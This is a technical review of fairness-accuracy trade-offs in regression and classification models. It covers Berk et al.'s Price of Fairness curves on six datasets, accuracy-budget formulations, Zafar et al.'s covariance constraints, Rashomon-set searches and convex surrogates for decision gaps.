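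Berk and colleagues chose a relative scale because the raw penalties differ so much in size between datasets that their curves are hard to compare. Scutari and colleagues also use a relative scale, dividing their version of the individual penalty by its value in the unconstrained model. The *fairml* software package (Scutari, 2023) includes that scale and lets users pick a level of unfairness between 0 and 1. Reporting the unconstrained model's penalty next to the PoF would prevent the confusion in the table.

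The loss is also measured relative to the unconstrained model's loss, which makes the price look low when that model predicts badly. A constant prediction has no penalty, so the price can never exceed the best constant's loss divided by the unconstrained model's loss. With squared error, this limit is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the unconstrained model explains. The limit is 2.5 for a model that explains 60% of the variation and 1.11 for one that explains 10%. A price of 1.10 would be modest for the stronger model but would remove nearly all of the weaker model's predictive value.

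A low Price of Fairness can also come from shrinking every prediction towards the average, which lowers all three penalties without changing anybody's rank. In linear regression, shrinking the predictions by 29% halves the penalty, and on the training data it raises the loss by only about 9% as much as replacing the model with a constant would. If the model explains 40% of the variation, the loss rises by at most 5.7%.

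### The six datasets

The study covered four yes-or-no outcomes and two real-valued ones.

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Records | Features | Groups | Smaller group | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 32,561 | 14 | Gender | 10,771 (33%) | Logistic |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | 1,994 | 128 | Race | 227 (11%) | Linear |
| COMPAS | Violent reoffending within two years | 3,373 | 19 | Race | 1,455 (43%) | Logistic |
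| Default | Default on credit card payments | 30,000 | 24 | Gender | 11,888 (40%) | Logistic |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 27,478 | 36 | Gender | 12,079 (44%) | Logistic |
| Sentencing | Length of prison sentence | 5,969 | 17 | Gender | 385 (6%) | Linear |

Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and Default from credit card users in Taiwan. The COMPAS features include the commercial tool's own violence score, sorted into low, medium and high, so the model partly reuses an existing prediction. In Communities and Crime, many of the police variables are missing for 1,675 of the 1,994 communities, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) page. Berk and colleagues added a marker to each column to record which values were missing.

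Berk et al. measured loss and penalty by ten-fold cross-validation, holding out each tenth of the data in turn, as they had when choosing γ. The curves therefore describe people or communities that the model had not been trained on. They ran the cross-validation once on each of the three smaller datasets. Their software was slow and unstable on the full Adult, Default and Law School datasets, so they ran the cross-validation three times on each, using a new random sample of 30% to 50% of the records each time.

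Two choices described earlier also affected the curves. Berk and colleagues used a new γ for every λ and a random sample of cross pairs, which for Communities and Crime meant 454 out of about 401,000. They kept the folds and the pairs the same across penalties, so chance differences between samples should not explain why one penalty appeared to have a higher Price of Fairness than another.

The logistic models minimised log loss, but the study reports their mean squared error. Berk and colleagues argue that if a logistic model generated the outcomes, it would also have the lowest expected squared error. Real outcomes seldom follow a logistic model exactly, so the price plotted for these four datasets approximates the Price of Fairness as defined.

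Later studies often use datasets with the same names but different contents. Scutari and colleagues keep only 810 of the communities, and their COMPAS data have 5,855 records. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) uses law school records to predict first-year grades instead of bar passage. Comparing the Price of Fairness between studies therefore requires comparing their data first.

### What the curves showed

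Berk and colleagues present their results in graphs, without tables of values, so their findings are more about shapes and rankings than amounts. They were most struck by how much the curves varied.

With the individual penalty, COMPAS and Default allowed large early reductions in the penalty with almost no loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point the loss rose steeply. Berk et al. describe a roughly fixed trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the other four datasets. That description can only be loose for the two linear regression datasets, at least on the training data, because shrinking the predictions removes half the penalty while adding about 9% of the error that predicting a constant would add. A coarse set of λ values or the changing γ might have made the curves look straighter than they were.

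On most datasets, achieving a given level of individual fairness reduced accuracy more than achieving the same level of group fairness. The exceptions were again COMPAS and Default, where the group penalty could reduce accuracy more when little unfairness remained.

The datasets are easier to rank by their PoF curves. As α fell, PoF rose only mildly on COMPAS and Sentencing but steadily on Communities and Crime and Law School. Part of the difference may come from how well the unconstrained models predicted, since a weak model has little accuracy to lose. Without each model's R², we can't tell whether PoF rose so little on COMPAS because the groups were easy to treat alike or because the predictions were poor.

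The penalties also behaved differently across datasets. On Communities and Crime and on Sentencing, the price rose at the same pace under every penalty. On Default, it rose substantially under the group and hybrid penalties but stayed much steadier under the individual one. In the shorter workshop version, Berk and colleagues explain how group fairness can have the higher price. If the unconstrained model has an individual penalty of 0.30 and a group penalty of 0.01, then α = 0.5 requires reducing the individual penalty to 0.15 or the group penalty to 0.005. The group target allows less unfairness in absolute terms and may be harder to hit.

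Separate models for the two groups barely improved the curves, and made them worse for some values of λ. Berk and colleagues suggest that the academic argument over whether models should use race or gender may therefore matter less than people had expected, at least for these datasets and for linear and logistic models. The PoF results include two exceptions. Compared with separate models, a single model had a significantly higher PoF for group fairness on Law School and a substantially lower PoF for individual fairness on Adult.

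The Adult result looks odd because an analyst with two models can always make them identical, so separate models should do at least as well as a single model. The choice of baseline may explain it. If Berk and colleagues compared the separate models with an unconstrained pair, that pair could have had a lower loss or a lower penalty than the unconstrained single model. A higher price would then not mean that the final models were any worse.

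### Why the cheaper options sometimes cost more

The baseline cannot explain all the surprises, because some also appear in the curves that use raw penalties. In theory, group fairness should never reduce accuracy more than the same level of individual fairness does. A model's group penalty is never larger than its individual penalty, so any model that meets an individual cap of 0.05 also meets a group cap of 0.05. Separate models should also never do worse than a single model, because a single model is the special case in which the separate models are identical.

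Both arguments concern the best possible model on a given set of data, but Berk and colleagues tested their models on new data. Their explanation is that group fairness and separate models are more prone to overfitting, so cross-validation tends to choose a larger γ, which pulls the coefficients towards zero and can reduce accuracy. Separate models can appear to have a large effect on the training data but bring little benefit on the test data.

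The sizes of the smaller groups make this plausible. In Communities and Crime, a separate model for the smaller group has 128 features but only about 204 communities to train on after a tenth of the data is held out. Such a model can easily fit chance patterns. Berk and colleagues also found that, for the same λ, cross-validation usually chose a higher γ for separate models than for a single one.

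The group penalty may overfit for a different reason. It depends on a single average over the sampled pairs, and a model with many coefficients can bring that average close to zero through small adjustments that happen to work for those pairs. The individual penalty discourages every large gap between similar people, which restrains the coefficients much as γ does. This account fits the explanation Berk et al. give, but they report no comparison with γ held fixed, which would have shown how much of the extra loss of accuracy came from γ and how much from fairness.

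### The constant at the end of the curve

The choice of γ may also explain why the models in the previous section approached a constant prediction as λ rose, even under the group penalty, although many useful models could have reduced that penalty to zero.

Other research confirms that closing an average gap need not flatten the predictions. Tierny and colleagues note that two groups can have the same average prediction but different spreads. Scutari and colleagues removed from each predictor the part that the sensitive attributes could explain. At their strictest setting, the resulting linear models still predicted much better than a rival method that had collapsed to a constant. They attribute the collapse to the rival method being able to keep only predictors uncorrelated with every sensitive attribute. But the rival method, like the group penalty, restricts only the predictors' combined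 effect, so correlations in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Such a collapse may therefore result more from how the software fits the model than from the fairness rule.

For Berk and colleagues' models, the most likely cause is the way they chose γ, though this is inferred from their description and they did not test it. They picked the γ with the lowest value of ℓ + λf on held-out data. A model with a gap of exactly zero on the training pairs will usually have a small gap on new pairs. If that gap is 0.05, the penalty is 0.0025, which adds 2.5 to the total when λ is 1,000. On outcomes rescaled to a variance of 1, a constant prediction has a loss of about 1 and no penalty, so its total is much lower. Cross-validation would then favour a γ large enough to make the predictions nearly constant, even though a far more accurate model had almost the same group fairness.

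If this is right, the group curves overstate the Price of Fairness at small values of α, where λ is largest. This doubt applies less to the individual curves, especially for real-valued outcomes, where the penalty itself pushes the models towards a constant prediction.

### Which communities did the study compare?

The results for Communities and Crime have a more basic problem. Each record describes an American community, and the task is to predict its violent crime rate. Berk and colleagues worried that police might assign officers using predictions that worked much better for violent white communities than for violent nonwhite ones, so they wanted to group the communities by race. In their appendix, they say they compared the percentage of Black residents, which they identify as the variable blackPerCap, with the percentages of white, Indian, Asian and Hispanic residents, which they identify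 as whitePerCap, indianPerCap, AsianPerCap and HispPerCap.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, defines blackPerCap as per capita income for African Americans and whitePerCap as per capita income for Caucasians. The percentage of Black residents is a different variable, racepctblack. The outcome, the violent crime rate, has a correlation of 0.63 with racepctblack and −0.28 with blackPerCap.

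The comparison doesn't even identify communities where Black residents earn more than others. The repository rescaled each variable separately to run from 0 to 1, and according to its description, comparing a community's whitePerCap with its blackPerCap is not meaningful. A higher blackPerCap value shows only that Black incomes in that community are high on their own scale.

Berk and colleagues may have used the right columns but reported the wrong names. If they used the variables they name, the smaller group of 227 communities is not made up of mostly Black communities, and the curves for this dataset do not measure the Price of Fairness for race. The steady rise in the curves would still be real, but it would describe two groups that nobody had a reason to compare.

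In later work with the same data, Scutari and colleagues avoid the problem by using the proportion of African American residents as a sensitive attribute, as does Scutari in the software package. The correct grouping matters beyond this one study because *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, lists Communities and Crime among the most used datasets for fair regression, and *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* used it in 2026. Communities and Crime was also one of only two datasets with real-valued outcomes in the 2017 study, so Sentencing, with 385 people in its smaller group, is that study's only test of fair linear regression free of this doubt.

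## How much bias reduction does a fixed accuracy budget buy?

The Price of Fairness measures how much accuracy an owner must give up to meet a given fairness target. Many owners instead start with the amount of accuracy they are willing to lose. A lender, for example, may be willing to accept 5% more prediction error and want to know how much unfairness that will remove. The lender can read the answer off the same trade-off curve or, for linear regression with the group penalty, calculate it with a short formula.

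### The same curve from the other axis

An owner with an accuracy budget b solves

minimise f(w) subject to ℓ(w) ≤ (1 + b) ℓ(w\*).

With a budget of b, the penalty can be reduced to the smallest share α of its original value for which PoF(α) is at most 1 + b. If PoF(0.5) is 1.05, a 5% budget halves the penalty. It cannot reduce the penalty further, because PoF is convex in α and so keeps rising as α falls below 0.5. Each budget up to PoF(0) − 1 therefore gives exactly one α.

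A budget above PoF(0) − 1 is larger than the owner needs. Many models within it may have a penalty of zero, and the software could return one that is less accurate than necessary, so the owner should ask for the most accurate of them.

Both problems allow any model at or below the cap. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) derives a closed-form trade-off curve for classifiers and plots the versions with a cap and with an exact target side by side. When the curve is convex, the two differ only at gaps larger than the unconstrained model's, where an exact target would force the owner to give up accuracy to make the model less fair.

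### A formula for linear regression

For linear regression with the group penalty and no γ term, measured on the training data, the previous section gave the curve as PoF(α) = 1 + C(1 − √α)². This formula follows in three steps from the definitions in Berk et al. (2017), though they did not derive it.

Let X be the table of features, with one row for each of n people, and let H = XᵀX/n. Mean squared error is a quadratic function with its minimum at w\*, so for any coefficients w,

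ℓ(w) = ℓ(w\*) + (w − w\*)ᵀH(w − w\*).

The group penalty, (a·w)², is the square of the weighted average gap, a·w, so reducing the penalty to a fraction α of its original value reduces the gap to √α of its original value. To achieve this, the coefficients w\* must change by some v with a·v = −(1 − √α) a·w\*.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (a·v)² ≤ (aᵀH⁻¹a)(vᵀHv), with equality when v is a multiple of H⁻¹a. The cheapest change therefore costs

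extra loss = (1 − √α)² (a·w\*)² / (aᵀH⁻¹a).

At α = 0 this is the cost of closing the gap completely, and dividing it by ℓ(w\*) gives C, which equals PoF(0) − 1. Setting the relative extra loss equal to b and solving for α gives

√α = 1 − √(b/C).

Since √α is the share of the gap that remains, a budget of b closes a share √(b/C) of the gap. To find C, the analyst only has to fit one more model, with the gap forced to zero.

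When every cross pair has a weight of 1, C has a simple interpretation, because H⁻¹a is proportional to the coefficients of a regression that predicts group membership from the features. The adjustment that closes the gap with the least added loss subtracts a multiple of that regression's score from each prediction. If the groups make up shares π₁ and π₂ of the data, and the features explain a share G of the variation in group membership, closing the gap completely adds π₁π₂ × gap² / G to the loss.

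Take two groups of equal size, a gap of 0.4 and G = 0.4. The added loss is 0.25 × 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.1, and if the unconstrained model's loss is 0.4, C is 0.25. Closing the same gap would add more loss if the features revealed less about group membership, because the model would have to rely more on weak indicators of group, which would add error to everyone's predictions. A model that uses group membership directly has G = 1. If adding group membership left the unconstrained predictions unchanged, C would drop to 0.1. Berk and colleagues saw little such benefit on held-out data, where separate models barely improved most curves.

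### What each budget buys

With C = 0.25, so that PoF(0) = 1.25, the formula gives these results.

| Accuracy budget b | Share of the gap closed | Share of the penalty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 36% |
| 4% | 40% | 64% |
| 9% | 60% | 84% |
| 16% | 80% | 96% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |

Closing the first fifth of the gap takes one percentage point of accuracy, and the next four fifths take three, five, seven and nine points respectively. Closing twice as much of the gap therefore takes four times the accuracy budget.

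The last two columns describe the same models, so a software vendor could truthfully say that 4% more error removes 64% of the unfairness, even though it closes only 40% of the gap. The gap is easier to interpret because it is in the units of the outcome. If a model predicts criminal sentences ten months longer for men than for comparable women, allowing 4% more error reduces the difference to six months.

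### Why the first cuts are cheap

Because the loss is flat at its minimum, a small step away from the unconstrained model raises the loss in proportion to the square of the step, while the gap shrinks in proportion to the step. A step one tenth as long closes a tenth as much of the gap but raises the loss by only a hundredth as much. The exact formula holds only for squared error with the group penalty, but the argument also applies to log loss and to the individual penalty.

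The trade-off curve is guaranteed to start flat only if the analyst measures the same loss, on the same data, that the model minimised. Berk and colleagues tested on held-out data, so their curves did not have to start exactly flat. That may help explain the roughly fixed trade-off they saw on four of the six datasets.

The square-root law also holds beyond linear models. In *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) consider every possible predictor, including those that use group membership. Their measure of unfairness matches people by rank within their groups, such as the median woman with the median man, and averages the squared distances between each group's predictions and a common distribution. They prove that leaving a share α of this unfairness loses (1 − √α)² as much accuracy as removing all of it, so halving it loses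 about 8.5% as much as full parity. The best predictor is the same blend of unconstrained and fair predictions that Tierny and colleagues use.

On this measure, the extra error from full parity equals the unconstrained model's unfairness, so the model's owner can estimate the whole trade-off curve before fitting any fair model. If the unfairness is 0.05 and unpredictable noise contributes 0.50 to the squared error, full parity raises the error by 10%.

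Real models also have estimation error, which comes from limited data. Chzhen and Schreuder show that any method that reliably meets the fairness target has an error at least as large as the estimation error or the error added by the fairness target, whichever is greater. In a linear example, they construct a method that matches this bound up to a constant factor. On a small dataset, the error added by a mild reduction in bias may therefore be too small to notice beside the estimation error.

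### Which part of the gap closes?

Two groups' predictions can be close together at the bottom of the range and far apart at the top, and the measure of unfairness determines where in the range accuracy is given up to narrow the gap. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) derives the most accurate predictions for two groups under three different caps on unfairness, all of which compare people at the same rank within their groups.

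With a cap on the average gap, the best method reduces the gap at every rank by the same amount, or closes it if it is smaller than that amount. With a cap on the root-mean-square gap, the best method shrinks every gap by the same factor. With a cap on the largest gap, it lowers only the gaps above the cap, bringing them down to it.

Suppose a model's salary predictions for men and women differ by $2,000 in the bottom third of each group, $6,000 in the middle third and $10,000 in the top third. The three fairer models below all add the same amount of squared error.

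| What the owner caps (invented figures) | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Average gap | $0 | $2,100 | $6,100 |
| Root-mean-square gap | $1,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Largest gap | $2,000 | $4,300 | $4,300 |

A cap on the average gap removes the whole difference for the lowest-paid people, but a cap on the largest gap does not reduce it at all. An owner who knows only the budget cannot tell which result it will produce.

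Wang and colleagues set the cap in absolute units, such as $3,000. Chzhen and Schreuder set it as a share of the original unfairness, which they argue is easier to interpret. But a share has the same drawback as α.

### Changing the decisions nearest the cutoff

A lender that only approves or refuses applicants can limit its loss of accuracy in a similar way. If it normally approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, refusing an applicant with a 51% chance lowers the probability of a correct decision only from 51% to 49%. In general, reversing the decision for someone with probability p of repaying lowers the expected accuracy of that decision by |2p − 1|.

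*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to find the decisions with the smallest decision gap for a given loss of accuracy. Its method changes approvals to refusals in the group with the higher approval rate and refusals to approvals in the other group, starting in each group with the people nearest the cutoff.

Suppose a lender's approval rates for two groups of equal size are 20 percentage points apart, and 1% of each group falls within each percentage point of score near the 50% cutoff. To close the gap, the lender refuses everyone in the favoured group with a 50% to 60% chance of repaying and approves everyone in the other group with a 40% to 50% chance. This reverses 10% of its decisions, and each reversal makes a correct decision 10 percentage points less likely on average, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. To halve the gap, the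 lender reverses 5% of its decisions, each with an average loss of 5 points, and accuracy falls by a quarter of a point. The loss grows with the square of the share of decisions reversed because the lender reverses more decisions and each additional reversal lowers accuracy more.

The loss of accuracy depends on how many people score near the cutoff. If g is the density of scores there (1 in the example), changing a share s of a group's decisions lowers that group's accuracy by s²/g. This formula doesn't hold when nobody scores near the cutoff. For example, if the lender's scores come in coarse steps and the lowest approved score is 0.60, even the first refusal lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.20.

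It also fails if the cutoff does not maximize the quantity in which the loss is measured. The hypothetical bank described earlier earns most with a cutoff of 0.7. Refusing someone just above that cutoff barely reduces profit but lowers expected accuracy by 0.4, while approving someone just below it raises expected accuracy by about as much. The calculation also relies on accurate probabilities. If an applicant with a score of 0.51 really has an 80% chance of repaying, refusing them lowers expected accuracy by 0.60 instead of 0.02.

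Dai and colleagues tried their method on three datasets: German Credit (1,000 records), Adult (46,443) and Heritage Health (184,308). Eliminating the decision gap lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German Credit and Heritage Health, and by slightly more than two points on Adult. These are best cases, because the method may choose any set of decisions, even one that no ordinary model would produce, and because they calculated accuracy from estimated probabilities instead of recorded outcomes. Changing the type of model that supplied the probabilities made no notable difference.

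They also drew random sets of decisions within the same accuracy tolerance. These were much less fair than the fairest sets within that tolerance, even though on a large dataset a typical random set loses nearly as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. An owner can therefore give up all the accuracy the tolerance allows and gain little fairness.

### A classifier with a loss cap

In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) designed a classifier around this kind of budget. Their motivation was the US principle that an employer may justify some disparity by business necessity but must keep the disparity as small as that necessity allows.

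They judge fairness by the p%-rule, which divides the lower group's rate of favourable decisions by the higher group's. US regulators have used 80% as a benchmark for this ratio. Because the ratio is not convex, they replace it with the covariance between group membership z and the signed distance from the decision boundary:

covariance = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ,

where N is the number of people, z̄ is the average of z, and θ is the list of coefficients. In logistic regression with two groups, the covariance equals π₁π₂ times the mean-score gap in log-odds, so reducing it serves the same goal as Berk and colleagues' group penalty with a constant d.

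The factor π₁π₂ makes covariances hard to compare across datasets. In the Adult data, where women are 32% of the records, a covariance of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of 0.46 in log-odds. In the other dataset Zafar and colleagues used, the smaller group is 5% of the records, and the same covariance corresponds to a gap of 2.2.

They propose one method that caps the covariance and minimises the loss, which is the direction the Price of Fairness takes. Another caps the loss and minimises the covariance:

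minimise |covariance| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + b) L(θ\*),

where L is the total training loss and θ\* is the unconstrained model. Both problems are convex, and as in Berk and colleagues' single-model setting, only the training uses group membership.

The budget caps log loss, which is only loosely related to the number of wrong decisions. If 1,000 borrowers have an average log loss of 0.40, their total is 400 and a 5% budget allows 20 more. That is enough for the scores of 500 repayers to fall from 0.51 to 0.49, and a lender with a cutoff of 0.5 would then refuse all 500. It is also enough for the scores of 49 repayers to fall from 0.90 to 0.60, and the lender would still approve all 49. A model owner who cares about decisions therefore has to check accuracy separately.

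Zafar and colleagues correctly write that a budget of zero ensures maximum fairness with no loss in accuracy, but such a budget usually doesn't reduce bias. Log loss normally has a single minimum, so only the unconstrained model satisfies the cap. (The exceptions include data in which some features duplicate others.) Even a very small budget does better. If the formula for linear regression holds approximately and C is 0.25, a budget of 0.1% closes about 6% of the gap.

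### Caps for individual people

A cap on total loss lets some people lose a great deal as long as others lose little. Zafar and colleagues therefore also offer a version with a separate cap for each person:

Lᵢ(θ) ≤ (1 + bᵢ) Lᵢ(θ\*).

These caps can be strict. With bᵢ = 5%, a repayer's score of 0.80 could fall only to 0.79. For it to fall to 0.50, bᵢ would have to be 211%.

Setting bᵢ to zero stops a person's chance of a favourable classification from falling only if their recorded outcome was favourable, a condition Zafar and colleagues omit from their explanation. If an applicant defaulted, a higher score means a higher loss, so the cap on loss stops the score from rising but not from falling. Zafar and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by directly requiring the people they want to protect to stay on the favourable side of the boundary.

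### Who gained and who lost

Zafar and colleagues tested their methods on two datasets, splitting each five times into 70% for training and 30% for testing. The Adult data cover 45,222 people, and the favourable prediction is an income above $50,000, which 31% of the men and 11% of the women had. The Bank data cover 41,188 bank clients, and the favourable prediction is that a client will subscribe to a term deposit. Of those aged 25 to 60, 10% subscribed, compared with 34% of younger and older clients. Zafar and colleagues treat the 25-to-60 group as the protected one, although it contains 95% of the clients.

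| Method | Adult | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the covariance, minimise loss | Men lost favourable predictions and women gained them | Younger and older clients lost them, with no gain for the rest |
| Cap total loss, minimise covariance | Men lost them and women gained them | Younger and older clients lost them and those aged 25 to 60 gained them |
| Protect approved members of the better-off group | Both groups gained them | Both groups gained them |

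In the Bank data, capping the covariance made the groups more equal without giving anyone a better prediction. Zafar and colleagues point out that this could be bad for the bank, which wants to find subscribers and would miss some it had previously identified correctly. This led them to the methods that cap the loss.

Protecting people who already had favourable predictions made the classifier less accurate at any given value of the p%-rule. If no approved man may lose his approval, women's approval rate can move closer to men's only if more people are approved, including some with weaker applications. In a test on 4,000 artificial records, the fairness constraint alone rotated the decision boundary. Protecting one group's approvals as well also shifted the boundary, so that more records fell on the favourable side.

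Zafar and colleagues present these results as graphs, so the directions of the changes are clearer than their sizes. They also compared the covariance cap with earlier methods. Kamishima and colleagues' penalty performed about as well, slightly worse on Adult and slightly better on Bank, but it requires each person's group to make a prediction. A method that changes which records the classifier learns from did worst and never reached the 80% benchmark.

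### Capping mistakes instead of loss

Several later methods keep the accuracy budget but search for models differently. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) defines a set of models that perform about as well as a benchmark, known as a Rashomon set, and looks for the range of disparities among them.

Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, cap the number of wrong decisions directly. They argue that earlier methods, which used convex losses in place of error counts, underestimate how much fairer a model can be within a given accuracy budget. The number of errors is not a convex function, so they use mixed-integer programming, which is slower but can still prove that a solution is the best one. To keep the problems manageable, they train on random samples of 500 people.

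In their budgets, 1% means 1% of the difference between the best model's error rate and the error rate of always predicting the more common outcome. If those rates were 14% and 22%, the difference among 500 people would be 40 errors, and a 1% budget would allow 0.4 of an extra error, which in practice means none.

Even so, such a budget can reduce bias a lot, because many different models make the same number of errors. Langlade and colleagues searched for the scoring systems with the largest disparities in each direction on the Default data. A scoring system adds up whole-number points for each feature. The figures below are the rate at which a model predicted default for men minus the rate for women, averaged over five samples.

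| Budget | Up to 15 features: lowest and highest | Up to 9 features: lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16.0 and +5.9 points | No such model |
| 5% | −18.5 and +7.7 points | −9.8 and −1.7 points |
| 10% | −21.5 and +12.0 points | −12.4 and −0.9 points |
| 20% | −23.6 and +13.7 points | −17.6 and +5.3 points |

With up to 15 features, the range includes zero even at the smallest budget, but with up to nine it excludes zero until the budget reaches 20%. Langlade and colleagues conclude that a lender that insists on a simple scoring system and stays within the 10% budget will inevitably predict default more often for women, but the averages support a weaker claim. The highest value at that budget averages −0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 10.8 across samples, so some samples probably allowed no gap or a reversed one. These figures also describe only the 500 people in the training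 sample, and a model that treats them equally may not treat other people equally.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, extend the method to more than two groups. They apply it to RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They first fit the most accurate scoring system they can to the records of 17,542 releases, then search among models of similar accuracy for the one with the smallest differences in error rates by age, sex and nationality. The resulting models are more accurate than the existing tool and have more even error rates across groups. Both improvements were possible because the existing tool was not on the trade-off curve. An organisation that measures its budget from a mediocre model may also be able to reduce bias and gain accuracy at once.

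*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a simpler approach, in which a firm trains many models, discards those below an accuracy threshold and looks for the one with the least disparity among the rest. This approach needs no special optimisation, but Dai and colleagues found that the success of such random searches varied between datasets.

### Budgets for neural networks

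In *Optimizing and Tuning Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fontana, Naretto and Monreale (2025) apply an explicit budget to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. They measure performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds. The budget is the number of F1 points the model may drop below the best score reached in training. In their hardest tests, each group is a combination of three characteristics, such as gender, race and age, and unfairness is the largest gap in decisions between any two groups.

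| Budget | California census: F1 and gap | COMPAS: F1 and gap | Medical spending: F1 and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.77 and 50 points | 0.69 and 75 points | 0.81 and 59 points |
| 0.05 | 0.72 and 30 points | 0.64 and 31 points | 0.76 and 20 points |
| 0.10 | 0.68 and 20 points | 0.62 and 25 points | 0.75 and 17 points |
| 0.15 | 0.65 and 17 points | 0.58 and 19 points | 0.71 and 18 points |

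The first 0.05 of budget reduced the gap by far the most on every dataset. Part of the slowdown after that comes from the method, because Fontana and colleagues asked only for a gap of 20 points or less, and the training doesn't reward going below that. This explains why the gap in the medical data barely moved after the first step. COMPAS is better evidence of diminishing returns, since its gap stayed above the target until the last step. Losing the first five points of F1 on COMPAS narrowed the gap by 44 points, losing the next two narrowed it by six, and losing another four narrowed it by six more.

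## Does meeting the convex constraint make the decisions fair?

The penalties in Berk et al. and the covariance cap in Zafar et al. both limit differences between scores. But a lender makes decisions by applying a cutoff to those scores, and a model can meet a limit on scores exactly while approving one group twice as often as the other. Meeting the convex constraint therefore doesn't guarantee fair decisions, and the lender has to measure the difference in decisions between groups separately.

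### Replacing the step

Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose score is above 0. Its decision gap is the approval rate in group A minus the approval rate in group B. Each applicant counts as either 1 or 0 in these rates, so small changes in the scores leave the gap unchanged until someone's score crosses 0, and then the gap jumps. A search that proceeds by small improvements therefore has no slope to follow.

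Researchers therefore replace the step with a smoother function φ and limit

(average of φ(score) in group A) − (average of φ(score) in group B).

A convex φ isn't enough to make this limit convex. The second average has a minus sign, which turns a convex function into a concave one, and the lender has to limit the difference in both directions so that neither group's average is much higher than the other's. For a linear model, φ has to be a straight line, because a straight line is both convex and concave.

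The linear replacement, φ(s) = s, turns the decision gap into the mean-score gap. Zafar and colleagues used it in their covariance cap. Donini and co-authors used it in 2018 for equal opportunity, averaging only over people with a positive outcome. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020), Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg show that the two constraints differ only by a multiplying factor.

In a second paper from 2017, Zafar and co-authors used φ(s) = min(0, s). This function measures how far each refused applicant falls below the cutoff and counts every approved applicant as 0. The resulting constraint is convex-concave, meaning it is the sum of a convex function and a concave one, and a search under it may stop at a local optimum.

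Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, estimate the decision gap with two functions. They first rewrite the gap as group A's approval rate plus group B's refusal rate, minus 1, so that neither rate has a minus sign. They then replace the step function in each rate with a convex function for one estimate and a concave function for the other. The lender caps the first estimate and sets a floor for the second, and both limits are convex constraints. With max(0, 1 + s) as the convex function and min(1, s) as the concave one, the true gap always lies between the two estimates, because the first function never falls below the step and the second never rises above it.

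Four people are enough to compare these replacements.

| Measure (invented figures) | Original scores | After subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in group A | −1 and 3 | −3 and 1 |
| Scores in group B | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 |
| Approval rates, A and B | 50% and 100% | 50% and 0% |
| Decision gap (A minus B) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Linear estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Convex-concave estimate | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Paired estimates | −2 and 1 | −1 and 2 |

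Subtracting 2 from every score has the same effect as raising the cutoff from 0 to 2. Group A's approval rate stays at 50% while group B's falls from 100% to zero, so the lender goes from strongly favouring B to strongly favouring A. The linear estimate is zero before and after the change. The convex-concave estimate is exactly right for the original scores but has the wrong sign after the change. The paired estimates contain the true gap, but neither pair narrows the range, because a decision gap always lies between −1 and 1.

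The linear estimate can also show a gap when the decisions have none, as in the earlier hiring example, where average scores differed but decisions were equal. Zhang and colleagues point out that a constraint based on such an estimate excludes some fair classifiers. A lender that relied on it might give up accuracy to fix a gap that didn't exist in its decisions.

### Where the relaxations fail

Changing the intercept adds the same amount to every score, so it shifts both group averages equally and never changes the mean-score gap. Lohaus and colleagues prove this for both linear constraints. Training can therefore set the intercept wherever the loss is lowest, regardless of its effect on the decision gap. When Lohaus and colleagues shifted the decision boundary of a model trained under the linear constraint on artificial data with two features, the decision gap changed but the mean-score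 gap did not.

A few extreme scores can also dominate an average. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that people whose scores in logistic models lay unusually far from the cutoff made up 7.6% of the Adult test data, 5.1% of COMPAS and 0.8% of Bank. Almost all of them were on the favourable side. Raising the score of someone already on that side by 10 moves the group's average as much as raising ten people's scores by 1, but it changes no decisions.

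A flexible model can meet the convex constraint without making its decisions fairer. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers that score people by their similarity to known examples, using 1,000 training and test records from the Adult dataset. They varied both the fairness limit and the penalty on complexity. When the complexity penalty was small, tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the decision gap in the test data. It narrowed the gap only when the models were simple. They attribute this to a flexible model's ability to satisfy the constraint by changing the scores of a few selected people, which leaves nearly everyone's decision unchanged.

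Donini and co-authors give a condition under which the linear estimate is close to the true gap. Because the condition isn't convex, they check it only after training. Lohaus and colleagues point out that by then anyone can compute the decision gap itself.

With the paired estimates, there may be no model that can meet the limits. For the two functions in the example, the upper estimate exceeds the lower one by at least 2, whatever the scores, so a lender cannot get both within 0.05 of zero. Zhang and colleagues derive adjusted limits that guarantee the decision gap stays below a chosen cap. Lohaus and colleagues tested a version of the method that Zhang and colleagues published separately, and found that often no model can meet the adjusted limits either. On their artificial data, no model met them for any cap up to 1.13, and a cap above 1 is useless because the gap can never exceed 1.

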